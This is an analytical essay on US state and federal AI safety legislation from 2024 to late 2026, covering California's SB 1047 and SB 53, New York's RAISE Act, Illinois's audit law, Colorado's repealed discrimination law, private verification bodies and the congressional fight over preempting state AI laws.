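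An analysis by the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the spring draft, which set duties for each stage of developing a very large model. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out the model helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or crimes of its own. A developer that could rule these out had to certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Other developers could still train their models, but had to guard them against theft, be able to shut down every copy and follow a written safety plan. After training, they had to test the models and could not release any that still posed an unreasonable risk of someone using it to cause such harm.

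A coalition of opponents complained that this made training impossible, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee's staff replied that the draft didn't require developers to rule out the dangers before training, only to take precautions if they couldn't. But the staff agreed that much of the wording was too vague. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, wrote in support of the bill.

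The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, also supported the bill but wanted independent audits, and it got them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the bill's duties. Legislators also made concessions to opponents. They removed the perjury penalty, replaced the proposed new office with a board within an existing agency, and mostly stopped the attorney general from suing before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

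The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Senator Scott Wiener protested in a statement from his office that Newsom had criticised the bill for doing both too little and too much.

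Newsom's objection about size can't have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also regulates by size. Both bills used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. SB 1047 also covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, while SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. More likely, he accepted SB 53 because it requires much less of those companies. Newsom had also written that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing and the law rested on evidence. By September 2025, Congress had done nothing, and he had a report from his own expert group.

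### What SB 53 requires

SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release models that were too dangerous, whereas SB 53 requires them to explain how they decide what is too dangerous. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists ten subjects that a large developer's published plan must cover, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

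SB 53 and New York's law let the states fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, but neither law specifies which tests a company must run. A company can therefore lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

The law gives outsiders some ways to find out what companies are doing. All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, must publish a report when they release a model. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. An advocacy group with a few technical staff can use this information to compare a company's plan with its behaviour, but a parents' group would get much less from it.

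The groups that wanted SB 1047 continued to support SB 53 even after the legislature weakened it. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York's law moves towards California's

New York started with a much stricter bill, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required yearly outside audits, protected employees who reported dangers and tied fines to what a company had spent on computing. By the time the Senate and Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, it no longer included the audits or employee protections, but it still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

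Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the text that legislators had passed.

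| | New York, first draft | New York, as passed | New York, final text | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Over $100m spent on computing | Over $100m spent on computing | Over $500m annual revenue | Over $500m annual revenue |
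| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10m | $1m | $1m |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30m | $3m | $1m |

A company that had spent $1 billion on computing could have faced a $50 million fine for a first violation under the first draft, $10 million under the bill as passed, and $1 million under the final law.

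Five of the eight rows changed between New York's bill as passed and the final text, all towards California's law. The wording also moved closer to California's. Gluck found that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require plans on the same subjects, except that New York's plans must describe how a company "handles" each subject and California's how it will "approach" it. This is much better evidence of copying than researchers had for smoking bans, where they could mostly see only which state had acted first.

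New York's bill was stricter than California's on most points, and California's example helped weaken it. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the amendment a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". That label fits the text, but the California effect, as David Vogel described it, occurs when strict rules raise standards elsewhere.

Hochul may have drawn on California's law partly because she wanted a weaker law, but the new text is stricter than the old text in places, so that can't be her only reason. For example, the new text counts a disaster that kills or injures 60 people as a catastrophe, and the old one didn't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reported that Hochul said the law built on California's to create a "unified benchmark". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the signed act and welcomed having similar laws in two large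 states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Industry lobbyists had made the same argument for uniformity when they urged states to copy Virginia's privacy law. The first state to pass a law that companies can accept seems to strongly influence later state laws. Safety groups are in a better position than privacy groups were because they helped write the California law, but they also have to live with what it left out.

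New York added an office in the Department of Financial Services to run its law, according to the final text from the New York State Senate. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and pay its costs. The department can write rules, whereas California's technology agency can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. The office gives advocates another venue, which is easier for charities to use because the tax limit on their lobbying doesn't apply to comments on an agency's rules.

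### Illinois and the return of the audit

Supporters of independent audits lost in California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in both California and New York in 2025. They won in Illinois on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The law made Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier-model law and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The rest of SB 315 closely follows the other two states' laws.

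From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo a yearly audit of how they manage catastrophic risk, which protects people in Texas as much as people in Illinois. This is the clearest AI example of extra venues giving the side that lost in one venue another chance.

OpenAI, which had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company calls this "reverse federalism". OpenAI may have come to accept the rules, or it may see agreement among three states as a way to discourage a fourth from passing a harsher law.

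Most legislatures had finished their regular sessions by July, so the number of states with frontier-model laws is probably still three in December 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Colorado's lost law

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care or a place at college. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company using such a system also had to assess its effects, tell people about it and let them appeal decisions that went against them.

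In 2024 the law firm blog Inside Global Tech described the Colorado act as a de facto standard for American AI legislation and predicted that SB 1047 would become another if Newsom signed it, but neither measure took effect.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act in May 2024 but had reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 but left its duties unchanged, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws*. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the federal Justice Department then challenged the act in court. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision about them.

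Job applicants, tenants, borrowers, patients and others assessed using these systems lost protection, especially those from groups that already face discrimination. Older civil-rights laws still protect them, but someone has to discover the discrimination first, and the 2024 act would have made companies look for it. Telling people that AI was used doesn't help much. Suppose a hiring system rejects 60% of applicants under 50 and 80% of equally qualified applicants over 50. A rejected 55-year-old who learns that the employer used AI still can't tell whether age played a part, because the pattern shows up only when somebody compares hundreds of applicants.

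Colorado legislators first delayed the act before either court challenge, so the challenges can't explain that delay. It is harder to say how much the challenges contributed to the repeal. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, so a technology executive's support for rules on catastrophic risk doesn't show how their company will treat rules on discrimination.

Much of the difference between Colorado and California probably comes from the number of companies involved. SB 53's full duties apply to a handful of developers, while Colorado's act applied to banks, hospitals, landlords and employers, which are found in every legislator's district. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, cites Colorado's act in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as an example of rules that add paperwork for firms that already have to obey other laws. He accepts that some uses of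 AI need checking in advance, but argues that relying too heavily on such checks burdens companies throughout the economy.

The complaint about cost is reasonable, and it also helps explain the politics. Frontier developers have fewer local allies than a hospital, which can bring its own doctors and patients to the hearing when it objects to a state law.

The delay probably made Colorado's act harder to defend. Washington lobbyists who defend an existing policy usually have the advantage, partly because people have adapted to it. But Colorado's act was on the books for two years without helping anyone win an appeal or requiring a single assessment, so nobody had a benefit to defend. Its opponents could already estimate what it would cost them. California's privacy law was much better protected because voters had limited the legislature's power to weaken it.

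### Which harms get laws

Frontier-model laws are a tiny part of what states do about AI, though they attract a lot of attention. The legislation tracker MultiState follows thousands of AI bills and finds only a handful each session that deal with catastrophic harm. The law firm Orrick's tracker, *AI Law Center* (2026), lists more than 160 state AI laws on subjects such as healthcare, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and how governments use AI. Its additions for January 2026 include laws on employment and housing.

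Children are a growing concern in state AI legislation. Orrick counted at least 19 new chatbot bills in the first weeks of 2026, including a California bill against chatbots in toys. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had filed rival ballot initiatives on children's use of AI in California, and merged them in January. Common Sense Media could bargain with OpenAI, which is much richer, partly because it could threaten to put its initiative to voters, as Alastair Mactaggart had done over privacy. Minnesota has passed what MultiState describes as a first-of-its-kind ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people.

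Harms such as sexual deepfakes suit state legislatures. A teenager whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture can explain the problem in five minutes, and almost nobody will argue for the other side. Discrimination is harder to show a committee because it often appears only in statistics, and legislators may also be less inclined to look for it.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found state government AI committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published a report. In these reports, the committees consistently gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks. They discussed the risks briefly and vaguely, and tended to treat them as isolated problems instead of considering how a system would affect people where it was used. Thakur works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on such questions, so the researchers may have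 been especially alert to omissions. Committee reports are not laws, but the paper cites an earlier finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws.

State AI safety laws differ in how far they reach, so the number of bills is a misleading measure of which groups gain the most from state venues. By that measure, child-safety groups gain the most and catastrophic-risk groups the least. But a frontier developer's safety plan covers the whole country, while companies can confine an age check or a change to a hiring system to the states that require it. Catastrophic-risk groups can therefore do well with three laws in large states, while civil-rights groups and unions need closer to fifty. Campaigning for that many laws would be expensive even if these groups won every time, and they lost in Colorado.

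### Handing the checking to private bodies

Few people outside the AI companies know how to carry out the audits that Illinois requires. Several states want to build up a profession of private checkers, usually called *independent verification organisations*. These bodies assess whether an AI system meets set safety criteria, under a licence or some other form of official recognition. States that rely on them delegate much of the judgement about what counts as safe.

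Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compared the state laws as of October 2026:

| State | Law | What it does | Must AI companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | HB 797, April 2026 | Orders a study of whether verifiers would be useful | No |
| Connecticut | HB 5222, May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved verifiers | No |
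| Illinois | SB 315, July 2026 | Requires yearly audits for catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| California | SB 813, September 2026 | Lets a state agency recognise qualified verifiers | No |

California also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 calls for verifiers to show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any AI company to hire one.

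Ball makes the most developed case for this kind of system in a paper written as a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Under the proposal, a government would authorise several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. If a developer chose to join one and met its standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover claims under civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

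Ball prefers this to a single government regulator partly because he thinks interest groups would find a single regulator easier to capture. Regulated companies know far more than the officials do, and officials who meet them every week tend to defer to them even when nobody is corrupt. But Ball worries more about teachers, doctors, lawyers, journalists and the many other professionals whose incomes AI threatens. A central regulator would give them a "legal chokepoint", where they could push for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful, such as a requirement for a licensed professional to review its work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly, and that an agency would present its decisions as technical judgements.

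Ball is right that a single regulator attracts everyone with a stake in its decisions. Whether this is a fault depends on who they are. A nurses' union that asks for human review of AI diagnoses may be protecting its members' jobs, their patients or both. Labour is one of the groups with an interest in safety, and a single regulator would be one of the few places where it could affect how AI develops without lobbying fifty legislatures. Private verifiers would be harder for such groups to influence, which Ball counts as an advantage but a union might not.

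Ball also points out that governments struggle to hire experts, adopt new technology and pay for enforcement. Competing private bodies might do these things better, but they would be competing for business from the companies they check.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to give generous ratings, and investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk.

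A verifier has the same temptation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer pays a verifier $2 million a year, and that the verifier's official recognition is worth $20 million in future business. Passing a model that should fail keeps the $2 million but risks the $20 million, so it is profitable on average if the chance that the state finds out and withdraws recognition is below 10%. Ball's proposal includes government oversight and safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would work only if the government checked enough of the verifiers' work to keep that chance high. Those checks would require some of the expertise that Ball doubts governments can hire.

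Kalkar and colleagues propose instead that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund and that an independent administrator assign each company a verifier. American companies already pay compulsory fees to fund the body that oversees their financial auditors. Illinois requires AI auditors to be financially independent of the developers they audit. That will be hard to achieve if developers choose and pay them, since an audit fee is a financial tie.

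Evaluators' ties to AI companies go beyond money. Evaluators and company staff often know each other, have worked in the same places and worry about the same risks. Developers also control what an evaluator sees and how long the work can take. Kalkar and colleagues work in AI evaluation and could gain from laws that require more of it, but the problem they describe also arose on the cigarette-testing committee, where nearly everyone with the necessary skills had ties to the industry.

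Civil-rights groups are also unhappy about what verifiers are likely to check. The Illinois audits and the main federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks in frontier models, and catastrophic-risk groups have the engineers to help write the criteria. Civil-rights groups would want verifiers to examine the hiring or lending system that an employer or bank actually uses, but hardly any of the new laws provide for that.

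Connecticut's pilot is the closest. Its verifiers will assess AI systems against standards that the state sets, which could cover discrimination. But participation is voluntary, and the companies with the worst systems have the least reason to join. A company that passes can also use the result in its defence in a civil case, which might make it harder for a rejected job applicant to win.

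## The fight in Washington over state AI laws

While California, New York and Illinois were passing their frontier-model laws, Republican leaders in Washington and much of the technology industry were trying to take away states' authority to regulate AI. They tried a budget bill, a defence bill, the president's own powers and ordinary legislation in turn, but by early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any state AI law. The 2025 proposals would have removed most of the states' authority over AI without setting federal rules in return, while the three leading bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

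### Two attempts inside larger bills

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have been vacuum preemption on a national scale, because it would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without putting federal ones in their place, as Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*

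The budget process suited the moratorium's supporters because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee got around the rule by rewriting the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

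That November, Republicans were looking for another bill they could use to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add the AI clause to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Members who disliked the clause would then have had to vote against the whole bill to stop it. President Trump endorsed the plan, but in early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for the clause.

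Both attempts were venue shopping within Congress. An ordinary preemption bill would have gone through committee hearings and needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Supporters picked routes that avoided this, but the conflict grew anyway.

### What the president and the FTC can do

On 11 December 2025, days after the second defeat, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, much as the Senate committee had proposed in June.

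An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. To get a state law struck down, the task force must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, as the Justice Department tried to do in Colorado.

In March 2026, the White House followed the order with a framework of recommendations to Congress. They have no legal force unless Congress acts on them.

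The order had also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful answers. The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but it doesn't bind courts, and a proposed one carries even less weight.

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that none of the documents behind these moves can erase a state law, and opposing them is fairly cheap for a group that already employs lawyers.

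States kept legislating after the order. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* describes new laws in Connecticut, Washington and Utah, and reports that Florida's House refused to advance an AI bill backed by Republican governor Ron DeSantis. It's hard to tell whether the order discouraged legislators there, but it could have an effect even if the federal government never wins in court, because a state that expects a federal lawsuit has to budget for one. Fear of legal costs apparently kept other towns in Washington state from copying Puyallup's smoking ban.

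### The June draft and its three-year freeze

In 2026 the administration became much more worried about AI itself. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. In June the White House set up voluntary testing led by the National Security Agency. Ten days later the White House used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone.

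Mythos also helped persuade Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to work on a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium. On 4 June they published a discussion draft of a national framework, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would have barred states and cities for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated what happens once a model is released, and enforced laws that apply to everyone.

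In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and hire a government-licensed verifier to check them every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that broke the audit rules for 30 days could have owed $30 million, far more than the $1 million maximum in California's law.

The exchange favored developers more than it appears to. The ban on state rules would have started immediately, while companies would have had a year to hire a verifier, and the ban and the audit requirement would have expired on the same day. A developer that waited until the deadline would have had three years without state rules on development and two years of audits. The draft also exempted the audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outside groups would have had trouble using them.

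State attorneys general could have signed up to receive the reports and sue developers. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would have blocked or paused theirs, so the federal government could have taken over any case it wanted.

It was unclear exactly which state laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and override a California law on disclosing training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the law firm DLA Piper expected state rules on companion chatbots to survive because they concern products already in use.

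Bullock thought a court might go further. Some federal statutes override only state laws that "expressly" regulate a subject, which a judge can check by reading the state law. The word "specifically" could instead lead a judge to ask what the law does in practice. In a case Bullock cites, the Supreme Court ruled that California couldn't ban the sale of certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. A state law on how chatbots talk to children could fail for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models. That reading is plausible, and a child-safety group would have had to pay lawyers to find out whether it was right.

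### A narrower freeze

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in just three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could still protect minors, regulate how people and companies use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. The summary gives no expiration date for the bar. It also describes the clause as aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, which is hard to reconcile with a bar on "new" duties. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, reads the bill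 as overriding new state laws.

The federal side of the bargain got stronger. Developers would have to publish edited versions of their audit reports, which advocacy groups could use. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which seems designed to prevent another improvised decision like the one on Fable 5.

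### The autumn bills

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) described the response. Under the draft, verifiers would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic has supported state safety laws, but its draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

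After the midterm elections, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act again so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Both also leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The three bills differ widely in what they would require of developers. Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so state laws would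 matter a great deal in the meantime.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | State rules that would survive | Who could still seek stricter state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Laws that don't single out AI | Almost nobody, unless the rule applied beyond AI |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Laws on released products and general laws | Groups concerned with how people use AI, and perhaps child-safety groups |
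| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Laws on use, minors and state purchasing, and general laws | Child-safety, consumer, civil-rights and labour groups |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some, in wording the company said it would change | Unclear | Unclear |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rule | All stronger laws | Everyone |

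### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for a national rule is that complying with many different state rules is expensive, especially for small firms. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company must follow five sets of state rules and that each costs $200,000. The $1 million total would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $5 million. This burden is a serious problem for laws on how businesses use AI, such as the one Colorado repealed, but a weak argument against frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on very large companies.

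Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found that Congress has mostly overridden state technology laws because it wanted uniform rules for a national industry, wanted to rein in one state that was setting policy for everyone, or needed expertise that only the federal government had.

The car industry's history shows how pressure for uniform rules builds. In the 1960s the industry first opposed California's exhaust limits, then argued that California was a special case. It asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep its own, and carmakers found they could tolerate two standards.

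The clearest example of Congress reining in a single state is its response to Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Within a month of the law taking effect, Congress had replaced it with a much weaker national standard. People who want Congress to rein in California on AI have a fair democratic complaint, because California's law sets what frontier developers must publish, and Texans have no vote there. But most experts thought Vermont's rule was mistaken, and food companies feared that other states would copy it. California's law is mild by comparison, and OpenAI, which once opposed it, has accepted the framework it shares with New York's and Illinois's laws.

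Expertise is the best of the three reasons for a national rule on frontier models. The federal government came to regulate nuclear power and medicines because few states could hire enough scientists. Bullock makes the same point about Illinois, whose audit law requires "demonstrated competence" of auditors but gives no agency the power to define it. Bullock doubts that Illinois could stop auditors from competing to be lenient, but thinks a federal regulator could. Federal officials could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a plan that Bullock calls bare-bones.

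A federal regulator helps only if its leaders want to regulate. Bullock admits that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety, but thinks the legal powers are worth creating now for a later official to use.

### The case for leaving the states free

The same history offers little support for the 2025 moratorium. Congress has rarely taken over a whole area of policy, and when it has removed state rules, it has typically replaced them with federal ones. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates the private companies involved.

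In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflicts among state AI laws had not appeared. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, covering subjects such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising. Colorado was the only outlier, and its law is now gone. The three frontier laws passed since then are closely alike, so a single federal version would save developers less than the word "patchwork" suggests.

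States also know some subjects better than Washington does. They already regulate insurance, schools and policing, and can adapt those rules when AI changes those fields. If one state's approach fails, the others can avoid it.

The risk of freezing the rules too early is more serious. Bullock worries more about the laws that states might have passed between 2027 and 2029, when AI will be more capable, than about those the June draft would have cancelled. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. If Congress adopted a decent framework in 2026 and then failed to update it, nobody else could update the rules.

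Supporters of light regulation also have reason to be wary of a single federal regulator. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame the federal regulators of nuclear power and medicines for slowing innovation. A single regulator can become a bottleneck, and a company that dislikes its decisions can't escape them by moving to another state.

A national food-labelling law suggests a possible compromise. In the late 1980s food manufacturers wanted one national rule, and state officials feared it would be weak and poorly enforced. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar design, although it depends on Congress being willing to strengthen the rules later.

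### Why some safety groups would accept the trade

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk need rules that cover a handful of companies, and a single federal law can do that. Bullock, who works on these risks, thought most of the AI safety community would support or at least tolerate a bill that replaced state laws on frontier AI with equivalent federal ones. He rejected the June draft because it would have displaced much more state law.

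A hypothetical example shows the tradeoff such a group faces. Suppose existing state laws rate 5 for strictness, and a proposed federal law would rate 7 but freeze state rules. Without the freeze, there is a 25% chance at the start of each year that some large state passes a law rated 9, which companies then follow everywhere. The states would average 6.7 over three years, making the federal law slightly better, but 7.9 over ten years, making it worse. A group that expects AI to become dangerous within three years should therefore be more willing to accept the freeze in exchange for the federal law than one planning for the 2030s.

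A child-safety group, by contrast, had nothing to gain for its cause from the June draft, which had no child-safety rules and might have cancelled some that states already had. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous" for this kind of reason. Unions also criticized it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a requirement in the draft to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, but a worker can't use a disclosure to stop an employer from relying on AI in a dismissal, which California legislators were trying to restrict.

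Not all catastrophic-risk groups wanted the trade either. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that overriding the states would be a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should do at least as much to protect people as to preempt state law.

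The July bill won over some critics by narrowing what states would lose. In *What They're Saying*, a selection of favourable comments compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls it by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Encode, which had sponsored California's bills, said it was meaningfully better than the draft. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, also praised it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favourable.

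Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases. It and Encode also signed the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation that asked the Senate to preserve states' right to go further. A group can sensibly support a bill while asking for better terms. Doing so takes staff who can follow the drafting week by week, which helps explain why policy specialists in Washington were more prominent in these negotiations than parents' groups in the states.

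### What a shared opponent could and couldn't do

The alliance against preemption in 2025 included child-safety groups, AI safety groups and politicians ranging from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, according to Transformer. Supporters of preemption had better access to power. Trump endorsed it shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who runs an organisation funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Preemption still failed. This is unusual, since in the study of 98 federal issues most existing policies changed when the administration pushed for it.

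Sharing an opponent therefore seems to have made up for the advocacy groups' small budgets when the task was to block a bill. State officials, who had their own reasons to protect their authority, also helped, as did AI's growing unpopularity with voters. Preemption's supporters offered nothing in return, which gave every group in the alliance the same reason to object.

Industry was not fully united once the offer improved, and the companies that most wanted to be free of state rules did not necessarily want federal ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the trade group NetChoice objected to the audits in the June draft, saying they could expose trade secrets.

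Passing a law has proved much harder for everyone. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A week earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. By December, only one of the three leading bills, the SAFE AI Act, had sponsors from both parties, and it was still a draft with one Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking.

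Dropping preemption removed the clause that had divided safety groups, but also the main thing Republicans and many companies wanted from a deal. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually acted when an industry feared a growing number of state rules more than one federal rule. A federal floor doesn't relieve that fear, because states could still add their own rules on top. Trump would also have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto.

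In early December, without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, more than a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. Bullock had warned in July that without a statute, officials would handle AI risks case by case and at their own discretion. That would give advocacy groups fewer formal ways to take part than they have in a legislature or a public rulemaking.

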